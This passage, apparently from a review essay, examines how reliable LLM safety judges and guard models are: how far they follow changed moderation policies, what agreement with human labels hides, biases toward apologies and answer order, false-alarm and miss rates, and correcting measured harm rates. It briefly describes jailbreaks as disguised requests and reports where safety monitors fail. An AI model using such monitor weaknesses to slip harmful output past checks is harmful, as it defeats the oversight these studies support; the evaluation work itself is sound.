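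When the judges received answers as well as requests, their accuracy fell much less under the changed policies, by at most about 4 points, even with the safety labels. The largest failures come from one test set that contains only requests.

The two prompts differ in wording as well as labels. The safety version describes low and high severity for each subject and says that high severity is unsafe. The numbered version states directly which content belongs in category 1 and which in category 2. That plainer layout may explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it, because most judges followed the ball-sports policy, which used the indirect severity wording.

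Numbers are not perfectly neutral labels either. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested the effect of renumbering the levels of a grading scale without changing their meanings. The judge's grades did not become more consistent in any of 35 combinations of judge and test, and the researchers conclude that the numbers themselves influence grades. A fairer relabelling test would also swap "1" and "2".

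### How far the result reaches

Alloula and colleagues tried only two changed policies on these categories, and both are blunt. One treats all encouragement of suicide as safe, which few platforms would do. A prompt containing that policy resembles an attempt to trick the model, and developers train models to resist such attempts, so some of the rigidity may be deliberate. That explanation does not apply to the any-mention policy, which is more cautious. Forums usually make smaller changes than either of these, such as allowing accounts of recovery while removing accounts of current self-harm.

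One company's staff wrote the requests in the two main sets, and Cohere's annotators labelled them. The multilingual set is not public, so outsiders cannot reproduce the main result. The judges were all released by March 2026. Telling them not to explain their answers may have hurt general models that do better when they reason in writing.

### Studies in which judges adapted

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, got a much larger response. They gave judges records of what AI agents had done and switched from a strict safety policy to a lenient one. The policies covered the same risks, but "must not" became "should avoid", for example, and "any violation" became "clear and significant violations". Each judge assessed 200 records:

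| Judge | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% |

Of the 516 changed verdicts, 515 went in the correct direction, from unsafe to safe, so the policy clearly affected these judges' verdicts. But the test doesn't check whether the verdict on each record should have changed. A judge that became more lenient about everything would get a perfect score for direction. The gap between 32% and 70.5% suggests that some judges changed far too few verdicts or far too many.

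Weng and colleagues' result may differ from Alloula and colleagues' partly because of the records they used. They drew their records from a sample in which half were ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the full dataset. If a judge departs from a policy mainly when it already strongly favors one label, the policy should change its labels most easily on ambiguous records.

Judges also reacted to edits that should have made no difference. Moving a policy's exceptions to the front, without changing them, flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond those that flipped when the researchers repeated a prompt unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no flips beyond that baseline. For every judge, switching to a lenient policy had at least three times the effect of any equivalent rewording, so Weng and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless edits with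 comparable strength. Still, an operator who reorganises a policy without changing any rule should rerun the tests.

Tests on chatbot conversations suggest that strict policies are harder to follow than lenient ones. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) had people grade 4,000 requests and answers on five levels of severity. The strict policy counted only the lowest level as safe, while the loose one counted the lowest three. Half the texts were harmful under the strict policy and a quarter under the loose one, so an evaluator that flagged everything would get an F1 of 66.7 and 40.0 respectively. On the requests, GPT-5 scored 71.0 under the strict policy, barely better than flagging everything, and 71.3 under the loose one, which was far better. Llama Guard 3 did no better than flagging everything under the strict policy, scoring 66.7 even with a threshold chosen for the purpose.

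Ding and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the second step to the operator. Their model, FlexGuard, estimates a category and a severity from 0 to 100, and the operator sets the threshold. With thresholds tuned on a small labelled sample, its F1 on requests was 84.0 under the strict policy and 78.3 under the loose one. In principle, an operator could approximate the swapped policy by setting a different threshold for each category. But thresholds cannot express a rule that separates recovery from current self-harm, and FlexGuard has no separate category for self-harm.

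A low flip rate is not always a bad sign, because most verdicts should stay the same when a judge gets a fuller explanation of the same policy. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models versions of Bluesky's policy that explained it more fully, 95–96% of each model's verdicts stayed the same, although the extra detail reduced excessive flagging.

A judge's explanation also doesn't prove that it applied the policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight models on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions, so a moderator who reads only the explanations might think the new definitions had worked.

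### Models trained to follow policies

If ordinary training creates the boundary, training on many conflicting policies might make it less fixed. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE this way and tested it on policy variations that were not in its training data, with good results for self-harm and sexual content. However, they report F1 over all the texts. Most texts may have the same label under several versions of a policy, and a judge can label those correctly without responding to the differences between versions. The test variations also covered the same seven topics as the training data.

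Two guard models show how narrow the benefits can be. The training data for *DynaGuard* (2025) includes rules unrelated to safety, such as never using emojis, while *AdaGuard* uses records of agents' actions under changing permissions. These are their accuracies on each other's tests:

| Model | AdaGuard's test | DynaGuard's test |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, 4 billion parameters | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 64.1% | 80.1% |
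| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 58.9% | 51.9% |

Both beat Qwen3Guard, which learned a fixed set of categories and found only 2% of the violations in DynaGuard's test. So training on policies helps, but each model did much better on policies like those of its own developers.

Even strong general models often misapply long policies. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to name every rule that a conversation broke, using policies that averaged about 21 rules. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. The share fell to 35.3% when some rules modified others, and to 12.9% when the researchers also rewrote the policy in invented terms.

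If errors on different rules were independent, 54.0% would correspond to about 97% accuracy per rule and 12.9% to about 91%. The drop to 12.9% still complicates the idea that judges follow any policy that does not conflict with their training, because the invented terms had no familiar safety meaning and GPT-5.5 did worst with them. The ball-sports policy was easy partly because it had one simple rule.

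### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would change one thing at a time. Researchers would take a few hundred texts on self-harm, sexual content and violence and have trained people label them under two realistic policies, chosen so that the right answer changes for about half the texts. They would also write matching policies of the same length and structure on a neutral subject such as sport. They would have each judge answer with the safety labels, with "1" and "2", and with the numbers swapped, keeping the prompts otherwise identical. They would also test each judge on a reworded version of each policy with the same meaning, to measure how many verdicts change because of wording alone, and run each judge with and without written reasoning.

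Researchers should score a judge on pairs of verdicts, where each pair covers the same text under two different policies. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this for images. When the right decision on an image differs between two policies, a model gets credit only if it is right under both. With 300 such pairs and a success rate of 70%, the margin of error is about ±5 percentage points. Researchers should separately count how often the judge changes its verdict on texts whose right answer is the same under both policies.

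The experiment also needs pairs in which the policy stays fixed and the text changes, because a weak judge may give the same verdict whatever changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small Qwen model assessed pairs of answers, one written to meet a criterion and one to violate it. Its verdict reversed as expected in only 37.7% of the pairs.

Suitable material from a real platform may already exist. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a collection of 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which received a different label after a policy change.

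If judges handle the sport policies and the numbered labels well but fail with "safe" and "unsafe", learned boundaries are the main problem, and operators could try neutral labels or a model trained on conflicting policies. If they fail equally on the sport policies, the rules are too complicated for them, and shorter policies or one question per rule would be a better remedy. If written reasoning removes the gap, Alloula and colleagues' result applies mainly to judges that answer immediately, which are also the most affordable for a busy platform.

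## Whether agreement with human labels shows that a judge is reliable

Developers usually defend a language model judge by showing that its labels match people's, and some recent results are impressive. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3 to grade the answers of reasoning models and the reasoning that came before them. The judges scored each text from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles, such as physical harm and child safety, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as unsafe. Three people graded 80 of the texts in the same way. The table gives the average kappa for each kind of pair:

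| Pair | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| A judge and a person | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| The two judges | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The judges agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other. This can happen when a judge makes fewer careless mistakes than a person. Suppose each person is right about 85% of texts and their errors are independent. Two people then agree on 74.5% of texts (0.85² + 0.15²), while a judge that is right 95% of the time agrees with each of them on 81.5%. But the judge's agreement rate is 81.5% whether its errors are scattered or all fall on one kind of text, such as texts that encourage self-harm in slang.

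Eighty texts are too few to tell whether the judges really did better than the people. The twenty scores per text give 1,600 comparisons, but scores for the same text are not independent, and pooling them raises kappa. If each text concerns only two of the twenty principles, two raters could both pass it on the other eighteen and each toss a coin on those two. They would agree on 95% of the scores and get a kappa of 0.47 just by recognising the topic. Pooling raises kappa for pairs of people too, so the comparison between judges and people is fair. But a pooled kappa of 0.74 does not show that the judges and the people agreed about which self-harm texts were unsafe.

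Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) checked a much larger sample in *IndicSafe*. GPT-4o labelled 60,000 chatbot answers in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal, and 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 of them. Kappa was 0.64 between the judge and the annotators, and 0.67 between annotators who labelled the same answers. This is good evidence that GPT-4o agreed with the annotators nearly as well as they agreed with each other. However, a senior reviewer settled the final human labels, which probably raised the judge's kappa a little.

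Even a judge this good can distort a study's results. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that only 12.8% of prompts led to the same label in all the languages. Some of that variation comes from the chatbots and some from the judge. If all twelve answers to a prompt deserved the same label, a judge with 90% accuracy and independent errors would label all twelve correctly only 28% of the time.

### What 80% agreement can hide

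*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in the role of mental health counsellors. GPT-4o mini acted as both client and judge, rating how harmful the counsellor's replies were from 1 to 5, with 2 or more counting as harmful. Two experts independently labelled 100 of the dialogues as harmful or not. The judge agreed with expert A on 86.8% and with expert B on 80.0%. Agreement was 77.9% when a dialogue counted as harmful only if both experts had labelled it harmful.

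The researchers describe this as strong alignment, but the three kappas were 0.33, 0.39 and 0.34. The published percentages imply the following counts, which leave out dialogues on which the expert was neutral:

| Judge's verdict | A: harmful | A: harmless | B: harmful | B: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 75 | 5 | 63 | 14 |
| Harmless | 7 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

Expert A considered 82 of 91 dialogues harmful, so a judge that always answered "harmful" would have agreed with A on 90.1% of them, more than the real judge did. The real judge agreed with expert B about 6 percentage points more often than always answering "harmful" would have. It was good at finding harm but poor at recognising harmless counselling. It flagged 5 of the 9 dialogues that A considered harmless and 14 of the 23 that B considered harmless.

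However, the judge is only part of the reason for the low kappas. Expert A called only 9 dialogues harmless, so the 95% confidence interval around the judge's kappa of 0.33 with A runs from about zero to 0.7. The experts also disagreed with each other. Both gave a definite verdict on 86 dialogues, and both called 62 of them harmful. At least one expert called each of the other 24 harmless. A called at most 9 harmless and B at most 23, so both can have called at most 8 harmless (9 + 23 − 24). The experts therefore agreed on at most 70 of the 86 dialogues (81%), with a kappa of at most 0.41. The judge agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

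False alarms matter a lot in this study because whenever the judge finds a dialogue harmless, the software revises the client's approach and tries again, up to five times. If a judge wrongly flagged 20% of harmless dialogues and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of five harmless dialogues 67% of the time. The reported rates at which the chatbots gave in to harmful requests or behaviour, from 91.4% to 99.7%, may therefore be too high.

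Lee and colleagues also had a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, label the counsellors' replies, to check whether GPT-4o mini treated models from its own company differently. They found no such pattern, but the two judges agreed on between 41% and 62% of the replies, depending on which chatbot had written them. This low agreement is a bigger problem than the bias they were testing for. One judge may have been much stricter than the other, in which case a chatbot's harm rate depends heavily on the choice of judge.

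### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistently a judge gives the same answer when it scores the same text again, while *validity* is how well its answers measure what they are supposed to measure. A judge that calls every text safe is perfectly reliable, but its verdicts don't distinguish harmful text from safe text.

The easiest test of reliability is to run the judge again on unchanged texts. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) did this five times with 12 models and three prompts each. They set the temperature to zero, which makes a model's output least random. Agreement between runs was at least 95.5% for every combination of model and prompt. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 9B were more consistent than GPT-4o.

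GPT-4o had the highest F1, at 0.96, on 534 items that covered harmful and illegal content, privacy, factual accuracy and other subjects. One person labelled all the items, so this score measures how closely GPT-4o matched that person's labels. If the labeller had misread one of the definitions, a judge that made the same error would have scored higher than one that applied the definition correctly.

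The researchers also asked six models to check and correct their own first verdicts. This made nearly all combinations of model and prompt perform worse, and lowered GPT-4o's F1 by about 0.01. So asking a judge to check its own verdicts can't replace outside validation.

### Translated and reworded answers

A harder test of reliability is to change a text in ways that should not affect the verdict and see whether the verdict changes. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) did this without human labels in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They started with 50 requests for advice or decisions in regulated areas, such as whether someone qualifies for a credit card. GPT-4o mini wrote five versions of each with different names and places, for a total of 300 requests. A second group of 56 requests covered violence, self-harm, harm to children,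 political misuse and crime.

GPT-4o mini answered all 356 requests, and Google Translate put the requests and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. GPT-4o mini also rewrote each answer in the advice group in ten ways, such as making it shorter, more formal or more cautious, or putting the conclusion first. Six judges then answered yes/no questions about whether each answer was safe, helpful or a refusal, and whether it included an explanation, gave enough warnings and handled cultural details well.

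The table shows how often each judge gave the same verdict on safety for different versions of an answer, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets:

| Judge | Advice, six languages | Advice, reworded | Violence group, six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% (undefined) | 98.9% (0.13) | 84.6% (0.50) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8% (0.29) | 98.2% (0.63) | 95.5% (0.75) |
| Command A | 98.7% (0.09) | 98.4% (0.08) | 94.6% (0.37) |
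| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% (0.51) | 97.5% (0.49) | 97.4% (0.79) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% (0.46) | 77.9% (0.34) | 94.7% (0.80) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% (0.58) | 84.8% (0.65) | 93.8% (0.76) |

Command A's agreement across languages was 98.7%, but its alpha was only 0.09 because it called nearly every answer safe. The two figures imply only about a dozen "unsafe" verdicts out of 1,800. If there were exactly 12 and they all fell on the same two answers, each flagged in all six languages, agreement would be 100% and alpha would be 1. If they fell on 12 different answers, each flagged in only one language, agreement would still be 98.7%, but alpha would be about −0.01. Command A was close to the second case, because when it called an answer unsafe in one language, it usually called the same answer safe in the others.

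Command A's verdicts were still nearly always right if nearly all the advice was safe. But its rare warnings depended mostly on the language, and an operator uses a judge to get those warnings. GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict on every advice answer in every language, so its alpha cannot be calculated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest raw agreement across languages and the highest alpha, because it used both labels often and was fairly consistent about which answers got each label.

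Every judge with an alpha for both groups was more consistent on the violence group than on advice. However, the violence group is a limited test of judging violent content, because GPT-4o mini mostly refused the requests or gave standard safety disclaimers, and recognising a refusal in Telugu is easier than deciding whether a violent story goes too far. With 56 requests spread over several subjects, the study also provides little evidence about self-harm specifically.

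Some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable, since a judge checking for risky financial advice could fairly accept a cautious version and reject an enthusiastic one. The judges also ran at their default temperatures, so some verdicts might have changed even if the text had not.

Gemini made one clear mistake when judging an answer in which GPT-4o mini predicted a woman's credit score in a single sentence with no warning. It called the English answer safe but the Hindi translation unsafe, and a human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict.

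The judges also disagreed with each other. They agreed on the safety of English advice 73.8% of the time, with an alpha of −0.04, compared with 92.0% and 0.60 for the violence group. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for much of the disagreement. It labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice, while the other judges mostly labelled it safe. But the judges' instructions listed advice in regulated areas, where bad guidance can do harm, as an example of unsafe content, so Claude may have followed them most closely.

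### Apologies, length and order

Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so a judge can learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested this with 11 judges that compared two answers and chose the safer one or declared a tie. In the first test, the judges compared each answer with a copy that began with an apology. For example, one chatbot had written tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory, and the copy contained the same tweets after an apology for being unable to respond.

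Every comparison should have been a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time. The copy's win rate was 97 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Nine of the 11 judges, including GPT-4 Turbo, favored the apologetic copy by at least 39 points. Command R favored the version without the apology by 49 points, and the larger Command R Plus chose each version about equally often.

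The second test was closer to normal use. The judges compared answers from two chatbots, and the researchers added an apology to all the answers from one of them. This raised that chatbot's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, so it could win 65% of comparisons against an equally safe chatbot. The order of the answers had a larger effect, up to 29 points.

Making one chatbot's answers longer without changing their meaning moved win rates by less than 2.5 points, a much smaller effect than people often assume. When judges compared an answer with its own longer version, most of those that had a preference chose the shorter one. Adding an invented source tended to make an answer look less safe.

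How often a judge agreed with people did not show whether it had these biases. The judges matched the majority of three trained annotators in 62% to 71% of comparisons. In most model families, the larger model agreed with the annotators more often, but larger models were not consistently harder to fool. If most safe answers in a validation set contain an apology, a judge can match the human labels by looking for apologies. A judge that agrees with people on one dataset may not do so on text from another source.

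The models in this test date from 2023 and 2024, and a judge that applies a written policy to one text at a time may be less sensitive to apologies than one that chooses between two answers. The effect is still large enough to be worth testing for, particularly when a developer uses a judge to compare a chatbot that apologises a lot with one that does not. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking judges narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation.

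Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, found that language models changed some hate speech verdicts when a text contained signs of the speaker's ethnicity, though larger models did so less. Not every such change is a mistake, because the speaker's identity can determine whether a slur is an insult or a reclaimed word.

### Weak categories and languages

A judge can also do badly in some categories or languages even when its overall agreement with human labels is high. In *RTP-LX*, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues tested ten language models from 2024 or earlier, along with Microsoft's moderation service, on about 1,100 prompts in each of 28 languages. Professional annotators graded the prompts for eight kinds of harm.

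Llama Guard matched the human majority more often than any other language model but had the second-lowest weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that accounts for how far apart two grades are. Most of the data was harmful, so a model could match many labels by repeating the most common one. Weighted kappa averaged 0.62 between human annotators, and GPT-4 Turbo, the best model, scored 0.22 lower.

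Even that comparison favors the models, because De Wynter and colleagues compared the people with each other but the models with the majority vote, which contains fewer mistakes than one person's labels. If each person is right 85% of the time, as in the earlier example, two people agree on 74.5% of texts, but an equally accurate judge agrees with the majority of three people on 81%.

The models were best at detecting insults, violence and sexual content, and much worse at detecting bias and microaggressions, such as asking someone where they are "really" from. The two Llama 3 models also failed at detecting self-harm. A good average could therefore mislead a platform that cares mainly about self-harm.

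All the models agreed less with people in languages that have less text online, with differences of up to about 10%. The gap can be much wider for a particular model and task. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave Llama Guard 4 their 300 advice requests, it classified 71% as safe in French and 30% in Hindi. The requests had the same meaning in both languages, apart from any translation errors, so agreement with human labels in French would be weak evidence of how well the model performs in Hindi.

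### Systems that disagree with each other

Two systems can both agree well with human labels and still often disagree with each other. If each matches the human label on 90% of texts, they can disagree on as many as 20%, because they may mislabel different texts.

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems that can detect hate speech: the moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective API, and the general models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. They generated 1.3 million sentences by combining "all" or "some", one of 125 groups of people, and a phrase that was usually hateful but sometimes neutral or positive. Some sentences also called for exclusion or violence.

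*AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, a summary from the Annenberg School for Communication at the researchers' own university, reports that some systems flagged sentences that others passed. The systems were more consistent about race, gender and sexual orientation than about education, class and personal interests. Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to flag a sentence. Both Mistral's service and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged slurs even in positive sentences, such as one saying that all members of a group are great people, while the other systems gave more weight to the overall meaning.

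Template sentences make it easy to change one word at a time, but they are much simpler than real posts. The comparison also had no human labels, so it cannot show which system was right, and the systems may define hate speech differently. Even so, the same sentence about the same group may stay up on one platform and be removed from another, and a supplier's agreement figure for its own system does not measure this difference.

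### Why a panel does not remove a shared bias

Taking a majority vote among several judges removes many of the errors they make independently, but not the ones they share. If an opening apology causes every judge to mislabel the same 5% of texts, adding more judges like them can't bring the error rate below 5%.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried to choose judges whose biases would cancel out. Their best panel included Claude 3 Sonnet, which tended to prefer the second answer, and Llama 3 70B, which tended to prefer the first. The third member, Command R Plus, was the judge least affected by most of the changes. The panel was much less biased than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the answers still affected its choices. Few judges preferred answers without apologies, so it was hard to offset the bias of the many that preferred answers with them.

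A vote can also overrule a correct verdict. If Claude Haiku 4.5 was right that financial advice counted as unsafe under the written instructions, a panel of the six judges in that study would usually have outvoted it. When one judge disagrees with all the others, an operator should read a sample of the disputed texts before deciding that judge is wrong.

### What a sufficient validation would contain

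The number of harmful texts matters more than the total. A validation set of 1,000 random posts may contain only a handful about self-harm, so its overall agreement figure says almost nothing about how many the judge misses. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for a judge whose true miss rate is 10%:

| Harmful texts in the category | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±12 points |
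| 100 | ±6 points |
| 400 | ±3 points |
| 1,000 | ±2 points |

The margins are the same for a false-alarm rate of 10%, but they depend on the number of harmless texts. A validation with 400 harmful and 400 harmless texts for each of three categories in each of two languages needs 4,800 texts, or 14,400 labels if three people read each one. A small platform could start with 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts for each combination, which would take 3,600 labels. The harmless texts should include news, fiction, prevention advice and other texts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones.

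At least two people, and preferably three, should label every text independently, under the same policy as the judge and without seeing its verdict. Their agreement with each other is the human baseline. The fairest way to compare the judge with people is to leave out one person at a time and check whether the judge or that person agrees better with the others. People may disagree for good reasons, so if their agreement is low, the developer should review the policy before concluding that the judge is wrong. An operator should be especially wary of a judge that agrees well with people overall but differs from all of them on one kind of text.

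Evaluations should report the miss rate and false-alarm rate separately for each category and language, together with the number of texts. Kappa alone is hard to interpret because it depends on how common harmful content is. A judge with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a kappa of 0.85 when half the texts are harmful, but only 0.49 when 3% are. Its raw agreement is 92.5% in the first case and 94.9% in the second.

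The last part is a set of reworded texts. The developer could take 100 texts from each category, half of them harmful, and make several versions of each by translating it, lengthening it, adding an opening apology or replacing a few words with slang. A person should confirm that each version still deserves the same label. The developer should also run the judge twice on the unchanged texts to see how many verdicts change by chance. If 1% change on a repeat run and 8% change when a text gains an apology, most of the 8% is due to the apology, even if the judge agrees with people very well overall.

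## Which errors evaluators make and whether confidence scores reveal them

Two evaluators with almost the same accuracy can tend toward opposite mistakes. In *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark that Yibo Hu of the Illinois Institute of Technology released in July 2026, the general model Qwen2.5-32B was right on 86.4% of items and OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini on 85.6%. But Qwen wrongly flagged 19% of the harmless items and missed 9% of the harmful ones, while gpt-5.4-mini wrongly flagged 10% and missed 19%.

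Hu built the benchmark from seven public datasets. BeaverTails contains chatbot requests with their answers, WildGuard and Aegis mostly contain requests, and XSTest contains harmless requests that sound alarming, with harmful ones for contrast. ToxiGen contains statements about groups of people, ToxiChat contains conversations from Reddit, and Ethics describes actions that people consider right or wrong. Each dataset contributed 198 to 200 items, about half of them harmful by its own labels. Every general model had to flag or pass each item and report its confidence. The even split matters because a model that flagged everything would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful items.

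To check the labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 25 items from each of six datasets. Their kappas with the original labels were 0.89 and 0.87 overall but only 0.68 and 0.61 on Aegis, where their kappa with each other was 0.91. The lower Aegis kappas correspond to about four or five disputed labels out of 25, so some apparent evaluator errors on Aegis may be labeling errors.

### False alarms and misses

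The last four models in the table are guard models. Their figures leave out Ethics, since they are not designed to judge everyday morality.

| Evaluator | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | 19% |
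| gpt-4.1-mini | 6% | 25% |
| Aegis | 19% | 17% |
| WildGuard | 13% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 35% |
| ShieldGemma | 4% | 50% |

Llama-3.1-8B caught 92% of the harmful items only because it flagged almost everything. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a comparison of 14 guard models, treats recall, the share of harmful items caught, as the critical measure for safety because missing harmful content is the greater risk. Llama would beat all four guard models in the table if recall were the only measure. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama that reasons in writing before it answers, had far fewer false alarms but missed 21% of the harmful items.

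These rates depend heavily on the prompt. Hu had the general models answer (A) to flag an item and (B) to pass it. When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. Rewording the instruction instead lowered it to 49%. OLMo went from missing 80% of the immoral actions in Ethics to wrongly flagging 73% of the acceptable ones.

An evaluator's errors also depend on the texts it scores. Mistral-7B wrongly flagged 65% of the harmless items from Aegis but 22% of those from BeaverTails. In BeaverTails, it also missed 38% of the harmful items.

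The threshold may explain part of the difference between Llama and OLMo. Hu counted an item as flagged when the model preferred (A) to (B), a threshold of 0.5. An operator could raise the threshold for Llama or lower it for OLMo. Hu has released every verdict and confidence score, so anyone can check how much this would help.

A moderation system can miss harmful posts despite good scores if its thresholds are badly chosen or it lacks rules for some categories. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* describes harmful posts that scored just below a fixed threshold, which the system treated exactly like posts that scored 0.10. Other harmful posts scored close to 1 in categories that the system had no rule for. The examples are visual categories, but a text classifier with fixed thresholds can fail the same way.

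Most of the models in *Safety-Flag* are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of the strongest models of late 2026. *BELLS-O* gives some idea of how errors change as models improve, because it tested related models on *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past a chatbot's safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4% of harmless requests in similar disguises, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, and the two caught about the same share of harmful requests. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2 but missed more harmful requests. The newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms in five of six pairs, and in three of those five it also missed more harmful requests. Improvements in general models may therefore reduce false alarms more than misses, at least for disguised requests.

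### Why guard models miss some harms

All four guard models in *Safety-Flag* had lower false alarm rates than the general models, which averaged 33% on the same items. But ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, and Llama Guard 3 missed about a third.

A guard model learns to answer "safe" unless a text fits one of its categories. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, compared with 14 in BeaverTails, and it missed most of the harmful BeaverTails items. Many of those verdicts were probably correct under its own policy. They are still errors for an operator who needs all 14 categories, and lowering the threshold is a poor way to catch a category the model never learned. WildGuard and Aegis were more balanced, but their training data overlaps with the datasets of the same names.

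A category that is too broad makes an evaluator flag too much. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) compares three evaluators on 258 annotated therapy conversations. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 2% of the annotations and ShieldGemma 1%, but Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "specialized advice", the category that also caused most of its flags on answers about pregnancy. Without that category, it would have flagged about 3%. An operator can delete the category from Llama Guard's prompt, but fixing a missing category may require a different model.

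### Correcting a measured rate

These errors distort any study that uses an evaluator to measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. Let r be the true share of harmful answers, a the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate. The evaluator flags a share 1 − m of the harmful answers and a share a of the harmless ones, so overall it flags:

q = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)a

Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's answers are harmful. At its error rates, Llama-3.1-8B would flag 0.05 × 0.923 + 0.95 × 0.848, or 85%, of all answers as harmful. The figure would be 12% for OLMo, 13% for gpt-5.4-mini and 6% for ShieldGemma.

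ShieldGemma comes closest to the true rate of harmful answers, but only because its errors happen to partly cancel out. In 1,000 answers, it would flag 25 of the 50 harmful ones and 36 harmless ones, 61 in total. If the chatbot improved until only 1% of its answers were harmful, ShieldGemma would still flag 4.3% of them all.

*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) compared Gemini's verdicts on 290 items with reference labels. Gemini missed 48 harmful items and wrongly flagged 24 harmless ones, so it counted 24 too few harmful items and underestimated their share by about 8 percentage points.

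If the error rates are known, the first equation can be solved for the true rate:

r = (q − a) / (1 − a − m)

For OLMo, this gives (0.116 − 0.098) / (1 − 0.098 − 0.541), or 0.05. Epidemiologists correct for imperfect diagnostic tests in the same way.

The correction becomes unreliable when a and m add up to nearly 1, because the evaluator then flags harmful and harmless answers at almost the same rate. If they add up to exactly 1, the formula divides by zero. For Llama, the denominator is only 0.075, so the formula multiplies any error in q by 13. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error is about ±2 percentage points for the share that Llama flags and about ±29 points for the corrected rate.

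The formula also gives wrong answers when its error rates were measured on different texts from the ones being scored. Suppose the formula uses a false-alarm rate of 9.8%, but OLMo's actual rate on this chatbot's answers is 12%. OLMo would flag 13.7% of them, and the formula would give a harmful rate of 10.8%, more than double the true rate. If the actual false-alarm rate were 7%, the formula would give a negative number. Differences this large are realistic, because OLMo's false-alarm rate ranged from 1% to 41% across the seven datasets. To compare two chatbots, a developer needs separate error rates for each.

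So people have to label some of the chatbot's own answers, and with a weak evaluator they might as well estimate the rate of harmful answers from labels alone. Labelling 1,000 harmless answers would measure OLMo's false-alarm rate to within ±1.8 points, which still leaves an uncertainty of ±4.8 points in the corrected rate of harmful answers. Labelling 1,000 random answers and counting the harmful ones gives ±1.4 points without any evaluator. The correction is more useful with an accurate evaluator. If the false-alarm rate were 1% and the miss rate 10%, then after labelling 1,000 harmless answers, the remaining uncertainty about the false-alarm rate would make the corrected rate uncertain by only about ±0.7 points.

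### Calibration

An evaluator that makes many errors could still be useful if its confidence showed which verdicts to doubt. It is well calibrated if about 80% of its verdicts with 80% confidence are right, and so on for other levels. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts:

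ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

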